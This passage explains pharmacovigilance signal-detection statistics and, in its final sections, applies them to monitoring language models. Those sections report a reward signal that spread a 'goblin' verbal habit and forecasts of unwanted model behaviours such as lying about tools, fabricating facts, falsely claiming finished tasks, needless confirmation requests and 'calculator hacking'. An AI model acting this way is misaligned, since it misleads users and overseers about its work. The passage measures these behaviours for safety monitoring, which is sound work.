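These thresholds are conventions, and some researchers use others. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for example, requires a PRR and an ROR of at least 3 and reserves its highest confidence for pairs that all four methods flag. According to EMA's addendum, the choice of threshold affects performance far more than the choice of measure. Reviewers waste time on false alarms if the threshold is too low, and find real side effects late or never if it is too high. EMA prefers to reduce false alarms by requiring more reports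 instead of a higher ratio, because requiring a high ratio can exclude drugs that increase a risk only moderately.

### Why one report can look alarming

Suppose another drug has 100 reports in the same database and another event has 10. The expected number of reports that mention both is 100 × 10 / 100,000, or 0.01. If one report mentions both, the IC is log2(1 / 0.01), or 6.64. By this measure, a single report that may be a coincidence looks more suspicious than twenty reports of jaundice with drug X.

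The confidence limits do not help much here, because the ROR formula gives a lower limit of about 14. Only the minimum of three reports prevents a flag. Such coincidences are bound to occur in a large database. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, point out that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 events produce 225 million tables. Most pairs will have no reports, but even if only a million had enough to test and 1% of those crossed the threshold by chance (invented figures), reviewers would face 10,000 false alarms.

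Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls a result towards "nothing unusual" when it rests on few reports. A simple version, which *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* uses, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count:

single report: log2[(1 + 0.5) / (0.01 + 0.5)] = 1.56

drug X and jaundice: log2[(20 + 0.5) / (1.2 + 0.5)] = 3.59

The single report falls from 6.64 to 1.56, while the result for drug X falls only from 4.06 to 3.59, so the order is now more sensible. The atropine study also gives an approximate lower limit, where n is the observed number of reports:

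IC025 = IC − 3.3 × (n + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (n + 0.5)^(−3/2)

This gives a limit of 2.8 for drug X and −2.2 for the single report, so the single report does not trigger a flag. If the expected count stayed at 0.01, a second report would raise the limit to −0.3 and a third to 0.7, enough to trigger a flag.

The 0.5 represents a weak prior belief that the pair is unremarkable. This prior strongly affects the score when there is only one report, but has little effect when there are twenty. The gamma-Poisson shrinker works on the same principle but uses the database to set the strength of the prior. It starts with λ, the ratio of a pair's true reporting rate to the rate expected by chance. If E is the expected count, the observed count n should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with mean λ × E.

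The method next estimates a prior distribution, which describes how λ varies from pair to pair before anyone looks at a particular pair's count. The prior is a mixture of two gamma distributions, which can take many shapes, fitted to the counts of all pairs in the database. Combining this prior with the observed count produces a revised distribution of λ for each pair. The EBGM, or empirical Bayes geometric mean, is a kind of average of that distribution. The EB05 is its fifth percentile, so the usual rule requires a 95% probability, under the model, that the true ratio is at least 2.

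With just one gamma distribution, with parameters α and β, the revised average would be:

average λ = (n + α) / (E + β)

Setting both parameters to 0.5 gives the same correction as the simple version of the IC. The two-part mixture lets the correction differ between pairs that look ordinary and pairs that stand out.

Suling and Pigeot warn that shrinkage can push a real side effect below the threshold. If the single report in the example was the first sign of genuine harm, the screen would not flag it until more patients had been affected and somebody had reported their cases.

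### Why the ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 19.8 does not mean that drug X makes jaundice 19.8 times as likely. The table counts only reports, and the database does not record how many people took the drug without trouble. Twenty reports could come from 20,000 patients or 20 million, and the PRR would be the same. William McBride could compare malformation rates with and without thalidomide because both were shares of births, but spontaneous reports do not provide such a total.

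The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the event. Suppose news coverage prompts another 1,000 people to report headaches with drug X. Jaundice now appears in 20 of 2,000 reports instead of 20 of 1,000, and the PRR falls from 19.8 to 9.9, although the drug's risk to the liver has not changed. Under-reporting and other biases can also distort the ratio.

The ratio still gives some indication of risk. EMA's addendum cites research that found a correlation between disproportionality and the relative risks that epidemiologists measured in patients. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation as weak and limited to known side effects, and they object to the growing number of papers that present disproportionality as proof of harm or use it to rank drugs by safety. Disproportionality is a reason to look at the reports. Specialists call it a "signal of disproportionate reporting"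 to distinguish it from a signal, which requires enough evidence of a possible causal link to justify further checks.

### Is the link new, and do the cases support it?

Reviewers must first decide whether a flagged pair is a signal in that stronger sense, a step called signal validation. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out what they should consider. EMA plans to update its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* to reflect a change in the law in 2025.

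Reviewers consider whether the side effect is already known. If drug X's official product information lists jaundice, regulators usually learn nothing new from the flag, although a known side effect that has become more frequent, more severe or longer-lasting can still count as a signal. Checking the wording is difficult because, as Cutroneo and colleagues note, product information often groups several MedDRA terms under one expression, and documents for similar drugs can disagree. A computer might therefore report that "subacute kidney injury" is missing when the text covers it under "acute kidney injury". Reviewers also check earlier safety assessments and may search the medical literature.

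If the link seems new, reviewers read the cases. Following the guideline, they check how many remain after duplicates are removed, and how many have convincing timing and no obvious alternative cause. Jaundice that began before treatment does not support the link. If most of the twenty patients developed jaundice two to four weeks after starting the drug, the consistent delay would strengthen the evidence for a link. More severe jaundice at higher doses, a plausible biological mechanism or related reports under other terms, such as abnormal liver tests, would also strengthen it. If twelve of the twenty patients had gallstones or viral hepatitis, the evidence against the drug would be much weaker, even though the PRR would still be 19.8.

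Reviewers must also consider how serious the event is and whether patients recover. They may investigate a few well-documented cases of liver failure before hundreds of reports of mild itching.

### Stopping and restarting the drug

A patient's response to stopping the drug is often more informative than timing alone. Doctors may stop a suspected drug to see whether the event subsides (a dechallenge) and later give it again (a rechallenge). If jaundice clears after the woman stops drug X and returns when she restarts it, coincidence is less likely. Because she is compared with herself, differences between her and other people, such as age or inherited disease, cannot easily explain the pattern.

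The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same thing would happen if the drug were not the cause. Suppose that 90% of drug-induced jaundice clears within a month of stopping the drug, and that 50% of jaundice from other causes clears in the same time (these figures are invented). Recovery then multiplies the odds that the drug was responsible by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5). If jaundice returns within days of restarting the drug in 80% of patients whose jaundice was drug-induced, but in only 2% of other patients, a recurrence multiplies the odds by 40 (0.8/0.02).

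Such evidence is often unavailable. Doctors rarely restart a drug that may have injured a patient, so many rechallenges happen by accident or because the patient has no good alternative. The test also cannot work for permanent harm. Stopping thalidomide during pregnancy could not reverse malformations that had already occurred. Failure to recover does not rule out the drug either, because an injured organ may take months to heal or never heal.

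Reviewers can combine these considerations in a questionnaire such as the Naranjo scale. Its ten questions cover topics such as timing, other possible causes, and the effects of stopping and restarting the drug. Reviewers classify a causal link as "definite" if the total score is 9 or more, "probable" if it is 5 to 8, "possible" if it is 1 to 4, and "doubtful" if it is 0 or less.

Lopez and colleagues tested a system of four language-model agents, each with its own task, that prepared evidence for these scores. A junior assessor turned the system's explanations into scores, and the resulting categories matched those of human experts for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs. The scores agreed 85.4% of the time on whether something else could have caused the event, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.27. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The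 system and the experts both worked mainly from software-generated summaries of the coded fields, not from the original narratives, which might have contained more evidence about other causes. A junior assessor also drafted the expert scores, so the two sets were not fully independent.

### How many possible signals lead to warnings?

EMA's annual report shows that its staff closed most of the potential signals they examined in detail in 2025 without validating them. Of the 1,201 potential signals, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from the medical literature. Staff closed 894 (74.4%), kept 99 under observation, and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33 went to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the expert body that recommends action across the European Union. Reviewers close a potential signal when the evidence at the time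 is insufficient, which doesn't show that the drug is harmless, and they can return to it if new reports arrive.

National authorities contributed another 27 signals, so the committee assessed 60 in all. By the end of the year, it had recommended changes to the product information for 26 of them, and for one of those it also recommended sending a letter directly to health professionals. It considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12, and 21 were still under assessment. The remaining signal, about hospital admissions among elderly people who had received a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine. The FDA likewise publishes *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* from its own database.

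### Searching without a list of suspected harms

One of the 26 signals that led to new product information concerned skin reactions at tattoo sites in people taking any of six cancer drugs. Few people listing harms to test for would have thought of tattoos, but disproportionality analysis does not require anyone to predict the harm. Once reports contain a drug and a coded event, software can build the table for that pair as it does for any other.

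Like a trait panel, MedDRA is a finite list, but its entries are names of events rather than tests that need prompts and a scoring rule. It can therefore include thousands of events that nobody suspects any particular drug of causing, and analysts do not need to decide in advance which of them are worth testing.

Analysts have to decide what kind of pattern to search for, because a screen of single drugs can miss harm that arises only when patients take two drugs together. Suling and Pigeot give the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug withdrawn in 2001 because its interaction with gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, increased the risk of severe muscle breakdown. An extended version of the gamma-Poisson shrinker looks for such interactions by comparing the number of reports that contain both drugs and the event with the number expected from the three pairwise links, which are between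 the two drugs and between each drug and the event.

The search also depends on someone noticing a problem and linking it to a drug. Yellow skin three weeks after a new prescription is easy to notice. But if drug X caused a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients, each doctor might see only one, attribute it to age and never send a report. The software would then have no unusual count to find, however many pairs it screened.

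## What do voluntary reports miss, and what has been added to them?

Most side effects never reach a reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and measured what share had gone unreported. The median share was 94%, and half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. In the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

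Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening skin disease that drugs usually cause, so a doctor who sees it has good reason to suspect a drug. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that Canada's reporting programme received 25 reports of the disease from 1995 to 2000. Hospital records suggested 674 cases, which means about 4% were reported. The diagnosis code also covered other conditions, so the 674 is an estimate. But 14 burn centres alone had admitted 250 patients with the disease, so the share of cases reported can hardly have been above 10%.

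If people reported every side effect at the same low rate, disproportionality would not change, because all four cells of the two-by-two table would shrink by the same factor. Detection would still come later. At a reporting rate of 6%, it takes 50 cases on average to produce the three reports that most screening rules require.

Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of admissions. (A figure above 100% suggests that the hospital records missed cases too.) No method of screening reports can detect a type of reaction that nobody reports.

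*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites research on why physicians don't report reactions. Their reasons include that the reaction was already well known (75.6%), that it was too trivial (71.1%) and that they were unsure of the cause (66.3%). When the aim is to find new side effects, missing reports of well-known reactions matter little. Physicians' uncertainty about the cause is a bigger problem, because a new side effect is uncertain by definition.

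### Distortions in the reports that arrive

Because a reporting database has no count of the people who took a drug, a rise in reports may reflect only a rise in sales. For example, if prescriptions triple from 100,000 to 300,000 a year, reports of dizziness could triple from 40 to 120 with no change in the risk to each patient (these figures are invented).

Publicity can also increase reporting. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, after cerivastatin was withdrawn over muscle breakdown, people reported the same problem more often with other statins. If news coverage raises the share of cases that people report from 5% to 20%, reports quadruple with no change in the number of injuries. Analysts can check whether the increase began before or after the news. Cutroneo and colleagues also say recent studies have found that publicity is less of a problem for signal detection than people once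 thought.

Reporting may then fall as a drug ages and doctors get used to it. If a drug harms 1,000 people every year, and doctors report 10% of cases in its second year but 4% in its sixth, reports drop from 100 to 40 while the harm stays the same. This pattern, called the Weber effect, is far from universal. *Diverging Safety Signals* compared three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports about nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year and later declined, but reports about the other two drugs did not. The decline in nusinersen reports might also reflect patients switching to another treatment.

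Sometimes the reported side effect is the illness that the drug was meant to treat. Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, found this in about 5% of reports in the FDA's database, including reports of diabetes as a side effect of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Software can catch such cases by comparing the reported side effect with the illness being treated, but other cases are harder to recognise. Thalidomide, now used to treat the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the primary suspect in 17,104 reports of death, but Maciejewski and colleagues think the cancer is the more likely explanation. An illness can also cause a different event that people blame on the drug. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, for instance, so pancreatitis will appear in reports about diabetes drugs even if the drugs don't harm the pancreas.

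Finally, one heavily reported drug can hide another's side effect, which specialists call masking. In the earlier example, jaundice appeared in 20 of 1,000 reports about drug X and in 100 of 99,000 reports about other drugs, giving a proportional reporting ratio of 19.8. Now suppose that 2,000 of those 99,000 reports concern drug Y, a notorious cause of liver damage, and that all of them mention jaundice:

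with drug Y: (20 / 1,000) / (2,100 / 99,000) = 0.94

without drug Y: (20 / 1,000) / (100 / 97,000) = 19.4

Reports about one drug can mask a problem with another until analysts remove those reports. Important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. The risk is greater in narrow comparisons. When that study compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder only with one another, methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the comparison pool, so the researchers repeated the analysis against reports about all drugs given to children.

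### Rofecoxib and the problem of common events

Regulators approved rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that in June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial called VIGOR, in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

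The FDA wanted a warning on the label, but negotiations with the industry took more than a year, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015). The text appeared in April 2002, in the less prominent "precautions" section. In September 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib than with a placebo after 18 months of treatment. A protective effect of naproxen could not explain that result, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug the same month.

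By then more than 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies that number by the 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe to get a potential 1.3 million extra events. This rough figure may be much too high, because many users took the drug for less time than the trial's patients did.

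Individual doctors could not easily have noticed such an effect. If doctors each had 100 patients on rofecoxib who had heart attacks at the rate seen in VIGOR, about 60% of the doctors would see no heart attacks over the length of the trial. Most of the others would see one, which they could easily attribute to age. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in contrast, affects about one person in a million each year, so most doctors who see a case will ask what the patient has been taking.

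Maciejewski and colleagues found, however, that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the reports about rofecoxib from 1999 onwards. Over the whole period, people reported heart attacks with rofecoxib about 18 times as often as expected. That figure includes reports made after the danger became public, and reports from lawyers grew substantially between the publication of VIGOR and the label change, while those from physicians stayed level. It therefore does not show how strong the evidence looked in 2000. Even an early excess of reports would not have shown whether these patients would have had heart attacks anyway.

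For other harms, voluntary reports remain a leading source of warnings. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites a count of 228 FDA drug safety communications. The initial signal came from the agency's reporting database for 87 of them (38%) and from randomised trials for 81 (36%).

### Testing the methods on known side effects

Researchers test a screening method on a reference set, a list of drug-event pairs that includes some they accept as real side effects and others they believe are unrelated. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

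Most reference sets contain side effects that were already well known when the reports came in, which makes them easier to find. To test early detection, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (*A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, 2014) collected 62 side effects that the FDA first added to drug labels in 2013. They added 75 unrelated pairs by randomly matching the same drugs and events and checking that the labels did not mention the combination. They then ran the gamma-Poisson shrinker on the FDA's report database as it stood in earlier years.

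| Reports received by | AUC | Median score (EBGM) of real side effects | Median score of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| End of 2009 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 | 1.68 | 0.54 |
| Third quarter of 2013 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 0.59 |

The method ranked most real side effects above unrelated pairs even five years before the label changed. But the usual rule for flagging would have missed at least half of the real side effects in every year, even with the reports available in 2013. The rule requires the lower limit of the score to be at least 2, and these side effects had scores below 2, so their lower limits were also below 2.

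Even these results may overstate how well the method works. FDA label changes rest partly on voluntary reports, so side effects that show up clearly in reports are more likely to enter the set, and undiscovered ones cannot enter it. FDA staff may also start investigating up to two years before a label changes, so the 2011 data may not predate their suspicions. Harpaz and colleagues excluded vague events and side effects that depend on another illness or drug, which are harder to analyse. The choice of pairs affects other tests too. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a study that found a significant correlation between disproportionality and measured risk, but the study used only 15 pairs, all chosen because the evidence for them was already strong.

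The share of a method's flags that are correct also depends on the mix of real and unrelated pairs. Suppose a method flags 80% of real side effects and 10% of unrelated pairs. In Harpaz and colleagues' set, where nearly half the pairs are real, about 87% of its flags would be correct. In a screen of 10,000 pairs with only 100 real side effects, it would raise 80 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only about 7% would be correct, even though the AUC would be the same in both cases.

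### Searching health records

Voluntary reporting depends on someone suspecting that a drug caused harm, whereas active surveillance searches health records for unexpected patterns. In 2007 the FDA began setting up the Sentinel Initiative, which draws on insurance claims and other electronic health data and aimed to cover more than 100 million people. According to Suling and Pigeot, such records include people who took a drug and stayed well, so researchers can calculate how often an event happens. At the rates found in the VIGOR trial, there would be about 50 heart attacks in the records of 10,000 rofecoxib users and 10 in those of 10,000 naproxen users, and researchers could see this difference even if nobody suspected rofecoxib of causing any particular heart attack.

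Counts of hospital stays can reveal some of what voluntary reports miss. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that stays for heart attack increased by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market and closely tracked prescriptions for rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib. But national totals cannot show whether the people who had heart attacks were taking the drugs. Showing that requires records that link each patient's prescriptions to later diagnoses.

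Insurers collect claims data to pay bills, so the data usually omit smoking, alcohol and body weight, and often the drugs that patients receive in hospital. If smokers are more likely to use a particular drug, the drug may therefore appear to cause heart attacks that are due to smoking. A diagnosis code may also be wrong, and a filled prescription does not prove that the patient took the tablets.

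Self-controlled designs deal with part of this problem by comparing the same person's time on and off the drug. A lifelong smoker is a smoker in both periods, so smoking cannot explain a difference between them. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2022), a review of 101 studies of health records, found that these designs generally did better than others. Average AUCs across many drug-event pairs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.81 for a self-controlled method. Disproportionality analysis, which was useful on voluntary reports, did about as well as guessing on health records.

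These averages are probably optimistic, because studies tried up to 126 combinations of settings and the review used the best-performing one. The same method's AUC could also vary by 20% to 30% between American databases. Reference sets mostly left out slow-developing harms, such as the skin cancer linked to Picato. Self-controlled designs are poorly suited to such harms because these designs work best when an event has a clear date and follows soon after exposure. Only one study in the review examined whether health records reveal side effects sooner.

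### Looking at the data again and again

A surveillance system should raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so analysts check the accumulating data every week or month. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If twelve independent checks each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46%. Real checks share earlier data and so aren't independent, which makes the true figure lower, but it is still well above 5%.

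Sequential tests raise the threshold to allow for this. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) compares the number of events so far, c, with the number expected without a drug effect, μ. When c is larger than μ, the evidence is:

evidence = c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

Analysts choose a threshold that keeps the total chance of a false alarm, over all planned checks, at 5%. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and 10 heart attacks would be expected by now. Nineteen heart attacks would give a value of 3.2, so monitoring would continue, while 20 would give 3.9 and trigger an alarm. A single test at the 5% level would need only 16, so checking repeatedly means that a real effect must produce more cases before analysts can act on it.

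MaxSPRT limits false alarms caused by chance but not those caused by bias. It needs a lot of historical data to estimate μ, and if the estimate is too low, collecting more data makes a false alarm more likely. This could happen if, for example, hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test and began diagnosing heart attacks that they previously missed. Analysts must also decide in advance which outcomes to monitor. Coste and colleagues cite a 2011 evaluation in which MaxSPRT and a related test had AUCs of 0.23 to 0.38, so they tended to rank unrelated pairs above real side effects. The review found few other evaluations of sequential tests, so it is unclear how far this result applies elsewhere.

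### Scanning many outcomes at once

Tree-based scans search for harms that nobody specified in advance. They look for an excess of cases at every level of the hierarchy of diagnosis codes, in which broad groups branch into specific conditions. This helps when doctors record one underlying problem under several codes. Suppose three neighbouring codes for liver disease each have 9 cases where 5 were expected. By the formula above, each code alone gives a value of 1.3, but their group, with 27 cases against 15 expected, gives 3.9.

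Testing thousands of codes and groups would normally produce many false alarms. To limit them, analysts commonly simulate thousands of datasets in which the drug has no effect and record the strongest excess among all codes and groups in each dataset. They then raise an alarm only if the real data contain an excess stronger than those recorded for 95% of the simulations. This holds the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but a modest real effect may be missed.

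A scan can pool only conditions that are close together in the tree. If a drug damages the skin and the eyes through one mechanism, the cases fall on distant branches, and each excess may be too small to notice. The scan also misses anything that patients never mention to a doctor or that has no code. According to Coste and colleagues, tree-based scans have found known side effects, but nobody had formally measured their accuracy or tested them on chronic conditions.

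### Measuring a method's own bias

Because none of these techniques removes bias, researchers also run them on negative controls, which are drug-event pairs believed to have no causal link. If the drug does not change the risk, the correct relative risk is 1. If the estimates average 1.3, the method or the data exaggerate risk by about 30%. *The Tell-Tale Heart* made a similar check with appendicitis, pneumonia and influenza, and abdominal aortic aneurysm. Hospital stays for these conditions did not follow the trend in heart attacks, so a general rise in hospital use was unlikely to explain that trend.

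Researchers can then judge a new result against the spread of the negative controls:

z = (ln(RR) − m) / √(s² + SE²)

RR is the new relative risk, and SE is the standard error of its logarithm. The negative controls' true errors, on the same logarithmic scale, have mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose a new drug has a relative risk of 1.6 for heart attack, with a standard error of 0.1. If we ignore bias, z is 4.7, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the negative controls have an average relative risk of 1.3 (m = 0.26) and s is 0.2, z falls to 0.9. An error of that size would not be unusual for this method, so the result is weak evidence against the drug.

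This correction assumes that the controls have the same biases as the pair under study, but some biases affect only one outcome. If doctors prefer a new painkiller for patients who already have weak hearts, its users will have more heart attacks but no more appendicitis. The negative controls would then look normal, and the drug would appear to cause heart attacks that its users were already likely to have. A supposedly unrelated pair may also be an undiscovered side effect, which would make the method look more biased than it is, and researchers may then dismiss a real harm.

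## Can the same monitoring find trait shifts in language models?

Drug safety monitoring studies real use and can find harms that nobody listed beforehand. A developer could monitor language models the same way by treating each model version as a drug, each unwanted behaviour as an adverse event and each user complaint as a spontaneous report. Most other parts of drug monitoring also have a counterpart.

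| Drug safety | Language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model version, including each fine-tune | A developer has a few versions, while a drug database covers thousands of drugs |
| Side effect | Unwanted behaviour | Developers share no standard vocabulary like MedDRA |
| Spontaneous report | User complaint | Complaints usually go to the developer, not to a regulator |
| Health records | Logged conversations | A developer can count every logged reply, good or bad |
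| Stopping the drug | Going back to the old version | The change can affect every user at once |
| Restarting the drug | Giving the new version the same prompt again | Engineers can repeat this many times without hurting anyone |

In 2021 Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harm that algorithms do in health care. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran et al., 2024) turned the idea into a list of practices. Patients, clinicians, hospitals, researchers and developers could report a suspected fault. A report would describe the error, the events leading up to it, and the system's version, hardware and software. Automatic logs often leave out the clinical setting, which makes an error hard to reproduce. To find the cause, engineers would recreate the error under controlled conditions and test what each component contributed to it.

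Balendran and colleagues argue by analogy and did not test the scheme. They also write mainly about medical AI, where a system often has a single job, such as detecting eye disease caused by diabetes. The ways such a system might fail are much easier to list than those of a chatbot.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring general-purpose models in hospitals by grouping together all the tasks that rely on the same ability. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally flag missing information in all three tasks, but too rarely for a pattern to show in any one. By pooling the flags, the hospital finds that the model leaves things out once its input exceeds a certain length, and can then shorten the input.

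Tree-based scans pool neighbouring diagnosis codes for the same reason, and both methods depend on how people define the groups. If a fine-tuned model became slightly more flattering in summaries, translations and advice, grouping results by ability would again split the evidence across groups.

### Counting goblins

OpenAI has traced one unlisted trait shift with the help of complaints. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained the model was oddly overfamiliar, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Staff looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. No drop in test scores had pointed to the habit, and the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

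The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. The sum is the same as for a proportional reporting ratio:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, on average, 78 times as often as other responses. Unlike a ratio from drug reports, this ratio compares actual rates, because OpenAI could also count the responses that didn't mention goblins.

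The concentration led staff to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, the habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, growing at nearly the same relative rate as in answers with them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

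The mentions of goblins did little harm, but staff found them much as regulators find a side effect, by following up complaints with counts. The complaints were about overfamiliarity, though, and staff counted mentions of goblins only because one researcher had happened to notice them. OpenAI retired the personality about four months later.

### Too few models to compare

In a drug database, the background rate for disproportionality analysis comes from thousands of drugs. A developer may have only three or four recent model versions to compare, and they may share a fault if they were trained in similar ways.

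Suppose a developer has 10,000 complaints about each of three versions of a model (these figures are invented). Flattery accounts for 100 of the complaints about version A, 400 about version B and 400 about version C. The proportional reporting ratio for version C is its share of flattery complaints, 4%, divided by the share for the other two versions combined, 2.5%. The result is 1.6, below the minimum of 2 that one common rule requires. Compared with version A alone, the ratio would be 4. Version B masks the fault in version C, just as a drug with many reports of a side effect can mask the same side effect in another drug.

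A developer may also move all its users to a new model within a day or two, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Researchers can compare patients on new and old drugs over the same months, but after a complete switch the developer can only compare the periods before and after it. Exam season or a news story about flattering chatbots could also change what people ask and complain about between those periods.

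*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weekly rates of 20 unwanted behaviours under successive OpenAI models to measure how much such background variation matters. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. The switch mattered more only for the behaviours that changed most. Some of the variation may come from changes OpenAI made to a model's instructions while it was in use, but those would also confuse a before-and-after comparison.

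The developer has an advantage over any doctor, because a developer can send exactly the same conversation to two models and compare the results. A doctor cannot give one patient two drugs on the same day and compare their effects, because the first drug changes the patient.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI uses this advantage in a method called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues pick messages at random from recent conversations between users and the current model, and delete everything after each chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

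An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. They add anything important and write final grading instructions for each behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is their forecast of its rate after release. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

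The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 also graded the last reply in each conversation. Of the 20 behaviours, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Flattery is not on the list, although one item covers replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The list is a trait panel, so only the audit can find behaviours outside it.

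### Predicting which way a behaviour will move

A developer first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had previously led models to produce any of nine kinds of harmful content. Over three model changes, the real rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

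Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties. The extremism prompts gave a failure rate of zero for every model, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation would have scored 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. With smaller changes included, the simulation scored 20 out of 27 and the challenging prompts 16 out of 27.

Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers made forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came after the release they were supposed to predict.

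### Predicting how common a behaviour will be

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
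| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some forecasts were very good. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, for example by inventing search results, about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But in the last three rows, the simulation predicted a decrease from the old rate, and the real rate rose. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the forecast for emotional reliance would have released the model expecting slightly less of it, and got two and a half times as much.

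The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat a very simple forecast, namely that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. They scored both forecasts with a standard formula, in which p is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad replies among the N that they checked:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse, so the prediction failed (p = 0.66). Its large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

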